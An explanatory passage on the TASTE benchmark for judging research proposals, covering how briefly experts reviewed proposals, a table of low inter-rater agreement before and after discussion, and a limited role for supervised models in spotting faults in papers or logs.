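A reader of the online announcement of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a proper chance to judge the proposals. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little reasoning and could not search the web, so the result is better evidence about quick judgments than about careful reviews. It also concerns proposals, whereas a reviewer of a finished paper can examine the experiments.

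People disagreed a great deal too. This table gives the percentage of comparisons in which researchers from the other discussion pair agreed with a preference, by how confident the person who expressed it was:

| | Weak confidence | Medium | Strong | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 56% | 49% | 59% | 53% |
| After discussion | 46% | 42% | 68% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not make the researchers' preferences more widely shared. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for strongly confident judgments after discussion, and that result comes from only 65 comparisons. The benchmark's 77% agreement is higher because it also requires a wide gap in scores. When the experts were unsure, there may be no reliable answer for a model to match.

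Models might still help find possible faults in a paper or a log, with an expert deciding which faults matter. They would need supervision. When Kirgis and colleagues gave Fable 5 the logs of their pilot runs and asked it to improve the harness, it made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to solve the main problems.

The figures from *TASTE* also suggest that one expert is enough when a paper is far from the borderline. Nguyen gave the lowest possible score with the highest possible confidence, and Africa was nearly as severe and as confident, so other specialists would probably have rejected those papers too. When a paper is near the borderline, a second reviewer could easily reverse the first one's verdict.
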